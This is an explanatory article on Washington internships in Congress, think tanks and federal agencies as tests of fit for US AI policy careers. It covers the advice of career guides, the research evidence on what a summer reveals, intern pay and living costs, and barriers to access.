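# Congressional, Think Tank and Agency Internships as Fit Tests for US AI Policy Careers

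## What do the career guides advise, and how do these internships work?

A policy internship is a short placement, usually a summer or a semester, in an organisation that makes public policy or tries to influence it. In Washington, DC, the main hosts are Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, which research policy and try to inform or influence it from outside government. Politico once put the number of students interning in the city each summer at 20,000.

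Advisers commonly recommend such an internship as an early step for people who want to work on US AI policy (the laws, export controls, technical standards and spending decisions through which government shapes the technology). They give two kinds of reason. An internship builds career capital, meaning the skills, contacts, credentials and knowledge that help a person get later jobs. It also serves as a fit test, an activity people undertake partly to learn, before committing to a career, how likely they are to do the work well and to want to keep doing it. An internship that reveals a poor fit can still build career capital, since an intern who dislikes working in a Senate office may leave with a credential that helps them get jobs for years.

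### Who gives the advice

Two nonprofits publish much of the advice for this field. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on using their careers to work on large global problems, published *Working in US AI policy* in 2019 and revised it in July 2023. It now sends readers to a November 2025 article, *The US AI policy landscape*, which compares the White House, the agencies, Congress, state governments and think tanks as places to work. The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs a career accelerator for people entering AI policy and publishes career guides online. The narrated edition of those guides, *Emerging Tech Policy Careers* (2025), has separate instalments on testing fit and on undergraduates.

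The advice from 80,000 Hours and the advice from Horizon are not independent of each other. *Many AI policy careers won't matter*, a February 2026 newsletter from 80,000 Hours, refers readers to Horizon's collection of more than 100 guides. Both organisations also rely heavily on the experience of people who have worked in Washington, so their agreement is useful but closer to one well-informed opinion than to two.

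The advice depends on career stage. Undergraduates are advised to spend at least one summer or semester interning in Washington before graduating, and to do several internships at different institutions if policy already looks like the right career. For them, directly affecting policy is a secondary goal. New graduates are advised to spend a year or two in internships or junior jobs, in Congress or at a think tank, before starting a master's or law degree. In *Policy and political skills*, 80,000 Hours adds that graduate school can take years without teaching students much about the job it leads to, so a junior role or internship beforehand is a way to check that the degree is worthwhile.

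For people with a graduate degree or years of technical work, the guides instead recommend policy fellowships, which are funded placements that usually last longer than internships and carry more responsibility. The 80,000 Hours career review *AI policy in the US government* lists fellowships and internships together but names fellowships as among the best ways in. It also warns against starting in a low-level civil service job, because reaching a senior post takes so long. This is in slight tension with the general enthusiasm for agency internships, though a summer internship doesn't commit anyone to a civil service career.

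The guides also disagree about how big a test an internship is. 80,000 Hours classes internships as cheap tests, alongside a conversation of a couple of hours with someone in the field, though it concedes that many people will need a real job, and perhaps a year in it, to find out whether the work suits them. The Horizon Institute for Public Service (2025), narrating a guide it last updated in January 2024, reserves "cheap" for tests that take hours or days and has a middle band for those that take weeks to months. Horizon's usage is better, because an internship can mean giving up a summer and moving to another city.

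### The four claimed benefits

The case for interning is that it provides a credential, contacts, learning and information about fit. Some of these benefits hardly depend on the intern doing interesting work.

An employer who sees a congressional internship on a résumé can infer that the applicant knows roughly how Congress works and cared enough to go there. The credential counts most in Congress, where graduates without one may struggle to get entry-level staff jobs. Think tanks and advocacy groups that try to influence Congress also value it, as do agencies to a lesser extent. A commenter on *Apply to Spring 2024 policy internships*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described applying to a congressional office without much planning, to test fit and build a résumé. The commenter now works in government and says the semester brought "some more credibility in D.C." However, TechCongress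 tells applicants for its congressional technology fellowships, in its *Application & Fellowship Resources*, that internships do not count towards the two years of full-time work it looks for.

An internship helps newcomers make contacts by giving them a title and placing them in Washington. Employers there often hire people recommended by someone they trust, and they never advertise some openings. A newcomer therefore needs policy contacts to get a policy job, and a policy job to make the contacts. An internship solves this problem because interns have a recognisable role that makes it normal to email a stranger and ask for an informational interview, usually a short conversation over coffee about the other person's work. 80,000 Hours says that 20 to 30 of these are not unusual for someone entering a new part of Washington's policy community.

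In *How to make the most of your summer in DC* (2026), Jarom Gordon, a Horizon staff member and former congressional intern, describes how the contacts lead to work. Gordon advises starting with colleagues in one's own office, asking each person who else to talk to, and using large receptions mainly to arrange later one-to-one meetings. A contact can then help by "flagging" an application, which means sending the hiring office a short note so that somebody reads it.

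Much of what interns learn is tacit. They see how a member offers an amendment, what the House Rules Committee does, and how people in Washington talk about an issue informally. They can also go to events. A fall 2025 intern, writing in TechCongress' *How Can Engineers Break Into Tech Policy?* (2025), recalled an early Capitol Hill panel on whether federal IT systems were ready for AI, and urged newcomers to read steadily and start writing early. Students who already attend college in Washington seem to gain less, and some who had interned in Congress rated what they learned about the policy world as rather low.

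Interns learn about fit by doing the work and by watching the people who do it well. They can ask themselves whether colleagues seem more often impressed or frustrated by their work, which tasks they look forward to, and how easily they build rapport in the office. They can also ask whether they share the traits of the staff who thrive there, or could develop them. The answers apply most directly to working in Congress and less to other institutions.

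Gordon calls the internship an experiment and wants interns to arrive with a hypothesis. For example, an intern who thinks a press job on the Hill might suit them can ask for press work and see whether they dread it. Wanting only to "test my fit for policy" gives an intern no basis for choosing which projects to volunteer for.

### What interns do all day

Legislative interns in Congress staff the front desk, answer phones, give tours of the Capitol and draft replies to constituents' letters. They also research bills, attend hearings and briefings, and write memos for staff. 80,000 Hours tells readers to expect to spend much of their time on the phones and not to expect to specialise in AI, but the balance between office and policy work varies a good deal. In *Completing a summer internship* (2025), a summer 2025 intern for Senator Angela Alsobrooks of Maryland described long days of policy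 research, memos, tours, hearings and meetings. Students on a January 2026 panel at Wesleyan's Gordon Career Center talked about constituent services, legislative research and policy communication.

Answering phones and giving tours is relevant experience for someone considering a Hill career, because the usual entry-level job, staff assistant, involves a lot of the same work. Gordon suggests that interns volunteer for constituent casework (helping a resident who has a problem with a federal agency) and for flag requests (orders for flags flown over the Capitol) because staff assistants handle them.

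Each member of Congress has a personal office, with staff in Washington and in the home district or state. Legislative interns work in Washington. Senate internships carry slightly more prestige, and Senate offices tend to be larger and more organised. House interns are more likely to do a high share of substantive work and to get to know the whole office. These are loose tendencies, and many individual offices are exceptions.

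Think tank interns usually work on a particular subject. A research intern can expect a mixture of research, communications and operations, while other interns join external or internal affairs teams. One student at the University of Wisconsin's La Follette School, for instance, spent a summer doing research with the health policy team at the Niskanen Center, a non-partisan think tank. Programmes within a large think tank often operate like separate organisations, so the team an intern joins matters more than the think tank itself.

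Internship postings from TechCongress, a technology policy nonprofit, describe work similar to a think tank intern's. The 2025 posting offered interns the chance to write or co-write blog posts, articles and press releases. The 2026 posting listed coding, data analysis, event planning and familiarity with website and mailing-list software as welcome extras. In both years, TechCongress asked applicants for a writing sample of no more than two pages. Gordon recommends think tanks that let interns publish their own pieces, because the next think tank will often ask to see a policy brief or blog post.

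Agency internships are the hardest to generalise about. 80,000 Hours notes that some agency staff design research programmes, some run laboratory experiments and others manage defence contracts, and it concludes that people need to judge their fit office by office. Within the Department of Commerce alone, the Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of advanced chips while the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates AI models, so a summer in one would reveal little about the other. In many policy offices, even fairly senior analysts spend much of their time drafting meeting notes, talking points and speeches for their superiors, and an intern who finds this anonymous work tedious may be a poor fit for such offices. Internships in national security offices may also bring a security clearance, which helps with later jobs in the same area.

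### How congressional offices choose

Each of the 535 personal offices in Congress runs its own internship programme, so candidates apply to each office separately. On 17 March 2025, the House's vacancy bulletin (HVAPS, 2025) carried a notice from Representative Rosa DeLauro's office, which asked for its own application form, a cover letter, a résumé, a writing sample of one or two pages and two references, all in a single PDF, by 5pm on 21 March. Other offices may ask for short essays and set different deadlines. Senate offices usually close summer applications in March and House offices in April, with interviews two to four weeks later. Some offices fill places much earlier. One student, whose account appears on Georgetown University's site, had secured a summer place with Senator Chuck Schumer by around January.

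The interview is typically the last stage, and the interviewer is often the staff assistant who runs the programme. That person wants someone pleasant who can deal with the public, so customer service experience helps more than applicants expect. The Georgetown student, for example, talked about working in a grocery store.

Congressional offices strongly prefer interns who grew up, live or study in the member's district or state, because members answer to voters there. For a House office, a tie to the district is ideal and a tie to the state is still good, but applicants with neither are at a much greater disadvantage. They need a convincing reason for choosing that member, or a contact who can flag the application.

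Congressional offices are more likely to take interns who share their politics. Staffers also tend to stay with one party for their whole careers, so an intern's contacts will mostly help on that side. 80,000 Hours counts a congressional internship among the obvious partisan signals, which can create opportunities in one party and rule some out in the other. Interning for a home-state senator is an exception, since a Democrat from a Republican state can easily explain having worked for a Republican.

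Summer has the most internship places and the most applicants. Fall and spring internships offer the same benefits with less competition, and many universities run "Semester in DC" programmes that help students find a placement and let them earn credit. Interning in the semester just before a job search also helps, because people who are still in Washington hear about openings.

Congressional committees hire interns separately from members' personal offices. Committees do most of the detailed work on bills, and their internships are more policy-focused, more prestigious and harder to get than those in personal offices. The majority and minority usually hire separately, though some chairs merge the committee's internship with the one in their personal office. It is sensible for first-time applicants to apply to both kinds of office, since a personal office is likely to accept them first and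 the experience should help them get a committee internship later. Outside organisations also place interns in Congress. The Asian Pacific American Institute for Congressional Studies, which appears on a House Democratic Caucus list, places 15 to 20 interns in member and committee offices for eight weeks in summer or ten in the fall.

### A good office or an AI office

The usual advice is to put the quality of the office first and treat a match on issues as a bonus. For applicants who care about AI, a match would be a member of Congress who works on it, or a committee such as Senate Commerce, which handles AI research and industry standards.

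Interns answer the phones even in the office of a member interested in AI, and any congressional office provides the credential and a general knowledge of Congress. Interns can also make contacts in AI policy from any office whose staff will introduce them. Offices do differ in how they treat interns. Some give them substantive assignments and mentors, while others put them in a separate room to do administrative work. Well-run programmes also tend to be in offices with capable staff, who are worth learning from and having as references. Pay, an orderly interview process and events for interns are rough signs of a good programme, but former interns are a far better source of information.

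Interning in an office that specialises in AI makes it easier to meet people who work on the subject, and they may value the credential more. Urgency is a stronger argument for choosing such an office. In the 2023 revision of its older article, 80,000 Hours suggested that growing interest in AI might make it advantageous to build career capital directly related to it. In its November 2025 article, it warns early-career readers against "tunnel vision" on AI roles, yet tells those who expect the key decisions within three to five years to move to AI-focused paths sooner. It then proposes shorter degrees, fellowships and congressional staff jobs, but not internships in AI-focused offices. This omission makes sense because urgency is a reason to get through the internship stage quickly, and a strong reference from a good office probably helps more with that than being close to work on AI bills.

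The argument is weaker outside personal offices. A committee or think tank intern may spend most of the summer on one subject, so the subject matters more there. Good offices also lose fewer people, as 80,000 Hours points out, so promotion is slower and vacancies are rarer. An intern at an excellent office may well have to look for a job in another one.

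## How much can a short internship reveal about fit?

*Advice for undergraduates interested in US policy*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls policy internships one of the best ways to test fit for a policy career. Anyone choosing between Congress, an agency and a think tank needs to know whether they enjoy the work, whether they do it well, and whether what they learn in one place would hold in the others. A summer internship in Congress can teach people a good deal about whether they like working there, but it is weaker evidence of how good they would be as staff, and it reveals very little about how they would do at a think tank.

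No study seems to have followed policy interns into their careers to check whether they judged their fit correctly. Little research on internships in general examines how they affect students' lives over time, a gap that Hora, Thompson and colleagues (2023) found surprising in *College Internship Study Report*. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes from personnel research, studies of other interns and of government fellows, and the accounts of people who have interned in Washington.

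### Enjoying the work

Of the questions that Horizon and other advisers suggest, interns can best answer which tasks motivate them, since only they know when they are bored. But interns do only part of a staff member's job, so the answer is most useful for tasks that are central to the job they want. An intern who can't stand answering phones should take that seriously, because staff assistants do it too, and promotion to legislative assistant, a mid-level job with responsibility for policy, can take two or three years in the House and three to five in the Senate. Disliking the phones is little evidence of whether they would like being a legislative assistant, who may cover five or six issues at once in a small House office and has to make judgments on subjects they haven't had time to master.

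Interns can also misjudge the workload because of when they intern. Staff often work 50 to 60 hours a week when Congress is in session, and sometimes late into the night before a deadline. Congress usually leaves Washington for August, so someone who interns mainly in late summer may see a much calmer office than the one they would later join.

Interns who care most about affecting policy are especially at risk of drawing the wrong conclusion about fit from a summer. Some former congressional interns felt that their work had little direct impact, but staff with several years' experience can have much more influence. One exception, an intern for Representative Ted Lieu, told Wesleyan's Gordon Career Center that most of the job was constituent work, but also described recommending a bill and seeing Lieu listed as a co-sponsor weeks later. Neither experience is a good guide to how much a legislative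 assistant gets done.

Another suggested question is how easily the intern builds rapport with people in the office, which depends on the office as well as the intern. A House member's Washington office is small enough for one difficult manager to set the mood for everyone, and a kind supervisor can make tedious work pleasant. Getting on with one's own office is probably necessary for a Hill career, but the job also requires building coalitions with people in other offices whom one may disagree with or dislike. That is harder, and interns get little practice at it.

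A few weeks can be enough to reveal a serious mismatch. Roll Call's *'Where am I?' Black staffers describe Capitol Hill* (2021) recounts how LaShonda Brenson interned in college for a member of the Congressional Black Caucus and quickly realised that the career wasn't for her. She saw few people who looked like her and many who were underpaid, and she couldn't afford to join them. She could observe these conditions directly, and a longer stay would not have changed them. Brenson took a PhD in political science and now studies the diversity of congressional staff at the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies.

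Internships in other fields also often fail to confirm what interns expected. Rothman and Sisman (2016), in *Internship impact on career consideration among business students*, analysed what 198 undergraduates wrote after finishing an internship. Only 54% confirmed their expected fit with the job function, and 45% confirmed their expected fit with the industry. If almost all of them had confirmed their expectations, we might suspect that interns learn nothing about fit. However, the study did not track whether the students' new opinions were more accurate than their old ones, and a business internship may resemble the eventual job more closely than a summer internship in Congress does.

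### Doing the work well

Politeness makes it hard for interns to tell whether their work impresses or frustrates colleagues. In *Integral or Irrelevant*, McQueen, Jenkins and Wiley examined 372 supervisors' evaluations of political science interns from George Washington University between 2013 and 2018. Slightly under half of the internships were in the US government, including congressional offices. Supervisors scored the interns from 1 to 5 on eight measures, such as dependability, initiative and quality of work, and the average for every measure was between 4.6 and 4.9. No supervisor rated an intern's performance unsatisfactory. The students were earning academic credit, which may have made supervisors gentler than usual, but an intern with a glowing evaluation can assume that nearly everyone else got one too. About half the supervisors never showed the intern the evaluation.

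The same supervisors were more forthcoming when the form asked how the student could improve. They mentioned communication and writing for 16% of interns, initiative for 13% and attention to detail for 10%. So an intern will learn more by asking what is wrong with a memo than whether it was good.

Some advisers with Hill experience go further and think that interns who come across as generally competent, and use that impression to build credibility, are likely to be a good fit for the Hill and sometimes for other policy institutions. This is plausible because interns and junior staff do some of the same work, and the overlap seems to be growing. In *When Interns Become Infrastructure*, Awan draws on House payment records and notes that offices now advertise specific roles, such as spring legal intern and fall press intern, which closely resemble the jobs of permanent entry-level staff.

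Personnel psychologists have studied a related idea, the work-sample test, in which job applicants perform part of the job. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues reanalysed decades of research on hiring methods and set out the practical lessons in 2023. They found that measures specific to a job, including work samples, job knowledge tests and structured interviews, tend to predict performance better than general measures of ability or personality. They also found that earlier researchers had overestimated how well most methods work. They estimate that the average correlation between work-sample scores and job performance is 0.33, down from 0.54 in the standard 1998 review. At a correlation of 0.33, if both measures follow a normal distribution, someone who scores in the top half on the sample has about a 61% chance of being in the top half on the job, compared with 50% if the sample had no predictive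 value.

An internship is a longer sample of someone's work than any hiring test, so it should reveal more about fit. But interns in different offices do different tasks, and nobody rates them against a common standard. Sackett and colleagues also caution that work samples don't generally suit entry-level hiring when people will learn the necessary skills after they start. Legislative assistants learn much of what they know about procedure and negotiation on the job.

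First impressions can also be self-fulfilling. Gordon observes that supervisors often give favoured interns more substantive work and more freedom, and recommend them first for vacancies. An intern who impresses in the first week may get better assignments, produce better work and leave with a job. Early competence would then appear to predict success on the Hill even if the first impression owed a lot to luck. An intern's reputation is probably a better guide to who will be hired than to who will be good at the job, or happy in it, five years later.

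Even honest feedback can reflect the conditions of an internship as well as the intern's ability. A new intern may write a poor memo because nobody explained that the member had already taken a position on the bill. Another may do excellent work only because staff passed on the easy tasks and quietly corrected the result. Staff have more context than either intern and are responsible when something goes wrong.

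To get around the limits of interns' own tasks, Horizon suggests that they watch their full-time colleagues and ask them about their work. An intern interested in legislative work could ask a legislative assistant to go through the past week hour by hour, then compare the answer with what they saw. The intern still has to guess how they would feel doing the colleague's job. People still in the office are also the ones who chose to stay, so it helps to talk to someone who left as well.

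Watching colleagues is also the only way for interns to judge whether they have, or could develop, the traits of people who do well there. Sackett and colleagues point out that practice improves performance on work samples and knowledge tests more readily than it changes personality or cognitive ability. So a 20-year-old who writes clumsy memos has less reason to give up on Congress than one who is miserable whenever somebody interrupts them.

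### Applying the answer to other institutions

A person can fit policy work well and still be a bad fit for Congress. Hill staff are generalists who handle several urgent tasks at once, have little job security and work in a formal hierarchy where junior people have little say. Someone who likes long blocks of concentrated work, or wants to become an expert on one subject, may dislike the job. Federal agency staff usually have narrower portfolios, more specialised colleagues and steadier hours, and have traditionally had better job security. Think tank research differs even more from congressional work, since a researcher may spend weeks on one paper.

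Agency staff also need to build coalitions and understand the politics of an issue quickly, so an intern who finds those parts of Hill work unbearable has learned something relevant to agencies. The basic qualities of a good intern also seem to be much the same everywhere. McQueen and colleagues found very little variation in supervisors' evaluations between government offices, non-profits, think tanks and businesses. An intern praised for reliability or initiative would probably have earned the same praise at any of these institutions, so it is a poor guide to which one would suit them.

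The reason for disliking an internship matters more than the dislike itself. In UConn School of Public Policy's *DC Summer Policy Experience* (2025), a student named Rebecca describes a summer in Washington that she had dreamed of but that left her preferring state government. She found that everything was incremental, that partisan bickering made it hard to pass anything, and that she neither saw the effects of her work nor met constituents. Her complaint about partisanship applies most directly to Congress, but her wish to see results might also count against some federal agencies, where rules can take years. It therefore seems fair to take the summer as a reason to leave Washington. Her next placement, with the Connecticut Land Conservation Council, should help show whether state policy suits her better.

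A good summer needs the same scrutiny. An intern who loved the pace and gossip of the Hill has little reason to expect to enjoy a think tank as much, but one who mainly enjoyed researching and writing memos has more reason to. Students who already know Washington from attending college there may mainly learn from an internship what a particular job is like.

### What happens to interns afterwards

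Economists describe the match between a worker and a job as an "experience good", meaning something people can judge only by trying it. This is a theoretical reason to expect internships to work as tests of fit. However, most research on internships has measured their effect on getting hired, and internships can have that effect without anyone learning about fit.

In a Belgian experiment, *Student Internships and Employment Opportunities after Graduation*, Baert, Neyt and colleagues (2019) sent 1,248 fictitious applications in pairs to 624 real vacancies for graduates, adding a three-month internship at random to one application in each pair. Employers invited 22.9% of the applicants with an internship to interview and 20.4% of those without, a relative increase of 12.6%. An earlier US experiment reviewed in the paper found an increase of 14.3%. Because the applicants were fictitious, these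 experiments measured the value of an internship on a résumé, not whether doing one helps people judge their fit for a career.

A previous internship also helps people get more internships. *Your chances of getting an internship are better*, an article in The Conversation, describes an American experiment in which applicants with a previous internship were about 25% more likely to hear back about a new one than applicants with other work experience. An intern can easily mistake this advantage for evidence of talent.

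Studies of real graduates are also hard to interpret, because ambitious students are more likely to intern. Baert and colleagues list 14 earlier studies, 12 of which found that interns did better on measures such as employment, pay or job satisfaction. Four of the 14 used statistical methods to account for this self-selection, and two of those four found no clear benefit.

Figures from Congress are just as hard to interpret. Awan reports that only 13% of House interns since 2009 have stayed in the House or returned to it, but over half of the congressional staff in a 2020 study said they had started on the Hill as interns, according to The Conversation's *Internships in Congress overwhelmingly go to white students*. Both can be true because there are many more interns than jobs. Neither figure measures fit. Many interns go back to college, some find policy work outside the House, and others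 want to stay but can't find an opening. By Awan's count, the number of staff assistants, legislative correspondents and aides in House offices fell from about 1,883 in 2016 to 1,574 in 2025, so not getting an offer is weak evidence of poor fit.

The nearest rigorous evidence about policy careers concerns fellows, who spend one or two years in government jobs and so do work closer to that of staff than interns do. Linos, Sciepura and Wall (2025), in *Getting Your Foot in the Door*, compared fellows in four US programmes with finalists who did not take part, tracking 2,141 people for up to 19 years. They measured how the two groups' careers diverged after the fellowship, which helps to separate its effect from earlier differences between the groups. Fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to hold a government job in the year after the programme, and a smaller gap remained until at least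 eight years after the programme began.

This could mean that fellows discovered they liked government, but it could equally mean that agencies hired people they already knew, which some of the programmes make easy. Linos and colleagues say they cannot identify the mechanism. Of the finalists who did not get a fellowship, 57% still worked in government at some point. Retention is also an awkward measure of a fit test, because a good test should persuade some people to leave, and an average effect doesn't show whether the right people stayed.

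### How far one summer should change someone's mind

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an intern starts with a 50% chance of being suited to Hill work. Suppose also that people who are suited to it have a good summer 80% of the time, and people who aren't have one 40% of the time, because pleasant colleagues and interesting events can make up for a poor match.

Among 1,000 such interns, 500 are suited to the Hill and 500 are not. A total of 400 suited interns and 200 unsuited ones have a good summer. Of the 600 who have a good summer, 400 are suited, so a good summer raises the chance that an intern is suited from 50% to 67%. Of the 400 who have a bad summer, only 100 are suited, so a bad summer lowers that chance to 25%. The bad result is more informative here because good summers are common even among unsuited interns.

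The same summers on the Hill are much weaker evidence about fit for think tank work. Suppose the chance of fit again starts at 50%, and people suited to think tanks have a good summer on the Hill 65% of the time, compared with 55% for people unsuited to them. A good summer then raises the chance of think tank fit only to 54%, and a bad one lowers it only to 44%. That six-point drop is little reason for an intern who hated Congress to give up on policy research.

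Real interns don't know these probabilities, and the first pair may overstate how much an internship reveals. If fit meant only performing in the top half, the work-sample correlation of 0.33 would raise a 50% chance of fit to about 61% after a good result or lower it to about 39% after a bad one. But interns also find out whether they enjoy the setting, which a work sample doesn't measure, so a somewhat larger change seems reasonable.

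The calculation should account for what the intern knows about the office. Suppose all the other interns were unhappy too, and that in an office this badly run, 60% of people suited to the Hill and 80% of those who aren't would have a bad summer. A bad summer there would lower the chance of fit from 50% to 43%, compared with 25% after a bad summer in an ordinary office. A second internship also helps separate fit from the effects of a particular office. After one good summer in an ordinary office, a second good summer in a different one would raise the chance of fit from 67% to 80%, if the two results are independent. Returning to the same friendly supervisor would add much less evidence.

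## What does an internship cost, and who is shut out?

A full-time summer internship in Washington can leave a student thousands of dollars worse off than a summer job at home, even if the internship pays. Congress now pays thousands of interns, but probably gives many of them too little to live on. Students without family money are the most likely to be shut out, as are noncitizens, whom congressional offices generally can't pay. Federal agencies used to offer a good paid alternative, but their internships have become much less dependable since 2025.

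### How Congress pays its interns

From 1973 to 1994, a House programme named after Lyndon Johnson paid for two-month internships in members' offices. Congress then provided no dedicated money for intern pay until fiscal year 2019. The first House allowance was $20,000 a year for each member's office, according to Scott and Alexander's *Congress's Paid Internships*.

The House allowance has since more than doubled, to $46,800 per office, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' budget summary, *Legislative Branch*. House members' offices have a total of $20.6 million for interns in fiscal 2026, and most House committees share another $2.6 million. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026) reports that the House committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would leave both amounts unchanged.

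An allowance doesn't guarantee that a particular intern gets paid. Each office decides whether to pay and how much, and it can take any number of unpaid interns (Eckman 2025, *Internships in Congressional Offices*). Paid interns are exempt from the minimum wage and overtime rules that protect other congressional staff. The House sets a minimum rate of only $1,200 a year, or $100 a month.

The maximum pay rate for House interns was $38,500 a year in May 2025, or about $740 a week, and may have changed since. The Committee on House Administration's *Committees' Congressional Handbook* (2023, updated June 2026) keeps the $1,200 minimum but directs offices to ask for the current maximum. It also limits paid interns to 120 calendar days in any 12 months. At the 2025 maximum, an intern would earn a little under $13,000 in that time. The limit applies separately to each employer within the House,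 so a student could in principle spend 120 days in a member's office and then another 120 with a committee.

Some House internships pay close to that rate. The House Human Capital Office, which handles personnel matters for the House, advertised a full-time internship for fall 2026 at about $3,000 a month. But if a member's office paid every intern the maximum, a ten-week internship would cost about $7,400, and the allowance would cover only six a year.

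Offices hire about twice that many. Awan reports that more than 5,750 interns worked in House members' offices in 2025, about 13 for each of the 441 representatives and delegates. The count covers the whole year and seems to include only interns whom the House paid. Awan (2026) told House appropriators in *Testimony of Omar Awan* that the data came from the House's published spending records, which wouldn't list someone who worked for free or was funded only by a university. The total is therefore probably higher.

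The $20.6 million comes to about $3,600 for each of 5,750 interns. Average pay could be higher, since offices can add money from their general budgets. Many interns work part-time or stay for only a few weeks, so $3,600 might be reasonable pay for some of them. But an office that hired 13 interns for ten full-time weeks each at the maximum rate would need about $96,000, more than double its allowance.

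Offices have good reasons not to make up the difference from their general budgets, which also pay permanent staff and, by Awan's account, had been flat since 2023. Eckman adds that interns paid from the general budget count towards an office's staff limit, while those paid from the allowance don't. It is therefore easier to divide the allowance into small stipends than to pay every intern a living wage.

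Senators have more to spend on interns. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Report 119-38* sets aside $7 million for interns in fiscal 2026, an average of $70,000 per senator, and the committee confirmed in its statement on the final act that the report's instructions apply. The amounts range from $64,300 per senator in the smaller states to $101,300 in California and Texas. California has more than 60 times as many people as Wyoming, but each of its senators gets only about 1.6 times as much for interns. Since offices prefer applicants with local ties, a Californian probably faces far more competition for each paid place.

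Senate committees get no separate allowance for paying interns. The Senate Appropriations Committee says committees have enough in their own budgets to pay interns "if they so choose". A committee internship may therefore be unpaid, even if senators on that committee pay the interns in their personal offices. Applicants who want a committee's more specialised work should ask about pay early.

### A ten-week budget

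Suppose a student spends ten weeks in Washington, paying $1,500 a month for a room in a shared house, $100 a week for food, $25 a week for local transport, and $1,000 in total for travel to the city, work clothes and everything else. The ten weeks would cost about $5,700. These are invented round prices for readers to replace with current ones. Suppose the student could instead live at home for free and earn $6,000 over the same ten weeks in a full-time job at $15 an hour.

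| Pay for the internship | Ten weeks' pay | Left after costs | Compared with the job at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid | $0 | −$5,700 | −$11,700 |
| Equal share of the House allowance | $3,600 | −$2,100 | −$8,100 |
| House maximum in May 2025 | $7,400 | $1,700 | −$4,300 |
| Think tank paying $20 an hour | $8,000 | $2,300 | −$3,700 |

All these figures are before tax, and the think tank wage is invented. Think tanks set their own rates, so applicants have to check each posting.

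The last column overstates the loss for students who would have to pay for rent and food wherever they spent the summer, but a student who can't get out of a lease near campus may pay rent twice. A deposit and the first month's rent also usually come due before the first pay cheque, so someone with no savings may be unable to accept even an internship that would eventually cover its costs.

Paid interns may qualify for help with transit fares. But paid House interns generally can't work remotely, so those from outside Washington have to find somewhere to live there.

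A shorter internship costs less, and Eckman notes that some congressional offices advertise ones of two or four weeks. At the same prices, four unpaid weeks would cost about $2,900, plus $2,400 in lost earnings. Four weeks might be enough time to discover a serious mismatch, though not to get much substantive work or a detailed reference.

Being short of money can also make an internship a misleading test of fit. An intern who waits tables every evening to pay the rent will be tired at work and miss the receptions where other interns meet people. They could easily conclude that they lack the energy for a Hill career, even though a staff salary would remove the need for a second job.

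### Agencies have become less dependable

Federal agencies used to have a clear advantage over Congress for students who needed an income. Pathways, the government's programmes for students and recent graduates, pays its interns and can lead to a permanent job. But an agency can keep an intern only if it has the money and permission to fill a post. After the federal hiring freeze began in January 2025, some agencies cancelled internships that students had already arranged for that summer.

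More cancellations followed in 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had promised 100 paid summer internships to students in CyberCorps. This scholarship programme pays tuition and living costs for students who agree to take a government cybersecurity job after they graduate. In April, CISA withdrew the internships because its parent department, Homeland Security, had no funding. According to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA cancels CyberCorps summer internship hiring amid DHS shutdown* (2026), some students had secured places only after months of confusion.

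These students had unusually strong claims to a place because the government was paying for their education and expected them to enter government service. Yet CyberScoop's *CISA cancels summer internships for cyber scholarship students amid DHS funding lapse* describes a growing backlog of CyberCorps graduates without jobs. An ordinary applicant has even less reason to rely on an agency internship or the job that is supposed to follow.

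Not every agency cancelled its internships. The technology office of the Department of War announced that 24 university students were spending the summer in its cyber programme (DoW CIO, 2026). That is a small number, but it shows why applicants should check individual agencies before ruling out the executive branch.

Fall internships carry a similar risk. Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when fiscal 2026 began on 1 October 2025, and the Congressional Research Service reports that the resulting funding lapse ended with an act dated 12 November. A student who had moved to Washington for a semester at an agency that closed could have lost six weeks of the internship while still paying rent.

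The government also launched Semester of Service in 2026, which places unpaid student volunteers on projects in federal agencies. Students work 8 to 20 hours a week for at least 90 days. At $15 an hour, the minimum term of about 100 to 260 hours would pay roughly $1,500 to $3,900. Students can keep a job or stay enrolled because the work is part-time, so the program might be a fairly inexpensive way for those who already live near a project to see how an agency works. It is a poor replacement for Pathways for anyone who needs wages or a direct route to a permanent job.

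White House interns were unpaid in 2021, when House appropriators proposed $4.5 million a year to pay them. Jaylin McClinton, a former White House intern, told Roll Call (2021) about going into debt to do the internship and about colleagues who "literally couch surfed". The White House began paying interns in 2022 but appears to have since stopped, so applicants may want to confirm the terms before they plan a budget.

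### Who gets in

When the House created its intern allowance, members argued that stipends were an important step towards widening opportunities for public service (Committee on House Administration, 2019). Pay Our Interns, a nonprofit that campaigns for paid internships, studied the programme's early years and found that it had a limited effect. The group's main explanation, as Roll Call summarised it in 2021, was that interns still couldn't live on what Congress paid them without other support.

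White students made up 76% of paid congressional interns but 52% of undergraduates nationally, according to the article in The Conversation on congressional internships, which drew on the same research. Black students made up about 7% of the interns and 15% of undergraduates, and Latino students made up about 8% of the interns and 20% of undergraduates.

These interns were all paid, so unpaid work can't explain the gap. Low pay probably explains part of it, since a $2,000 stipend helps most if someone else can cover the rest of an intern's living expenses. Raising pay would do little about the advantages of local ties or a contact who can flag an application.

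The figures describe 2019, when the allowance was new and less than half its current size. Awan found that House offices had about one intern for every ten staff members in 2020 and two for every ten in 2025, and interns' backgrounds may have changed as their numbers grew. No comparable national count seems to exist for recent years, but the House Intern Resource Office, which Congress created, should produce one. The office is legally required to collect demographic information about interns, examine unequal access and study a possible stipend programme, according to a summary of the law by PolicyRisk (2026).

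A student who can't afford a summer in Washington can still test their fit for policy work in cheaper ways, but will find it much harder to replace the credential an internship provides.

### Citizenship and legal protection

Federal spending law generally bars congressional offices from paying noncitizens with public money. There are exceptions, and Eckman notes that different rules may apply to permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum. Applicants in these groups can ask the office to check whether it can pay them. The House and Senate refer offices to their own lawyers and ethics committees for such cases.

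People in the Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals programme (DACA), which protects some immigrants who came to the US as children, still cannot do paid work in Congress. In May 2026, Representative Pete Aguilar proposed an amendment on their employment in the legislative branch. The House Appropriations Committee rejected it 32 to 30.

A member may still accept a foreign national as an unpaid intern, but under ethics guidance, offices should not give foreign nationals work that could influence US policy to the benefit of their home country. In AI policy, for example, an office might reasonably keep an intern from a country affected by US chip export controls away from work on those controls, even if that was why they applied.

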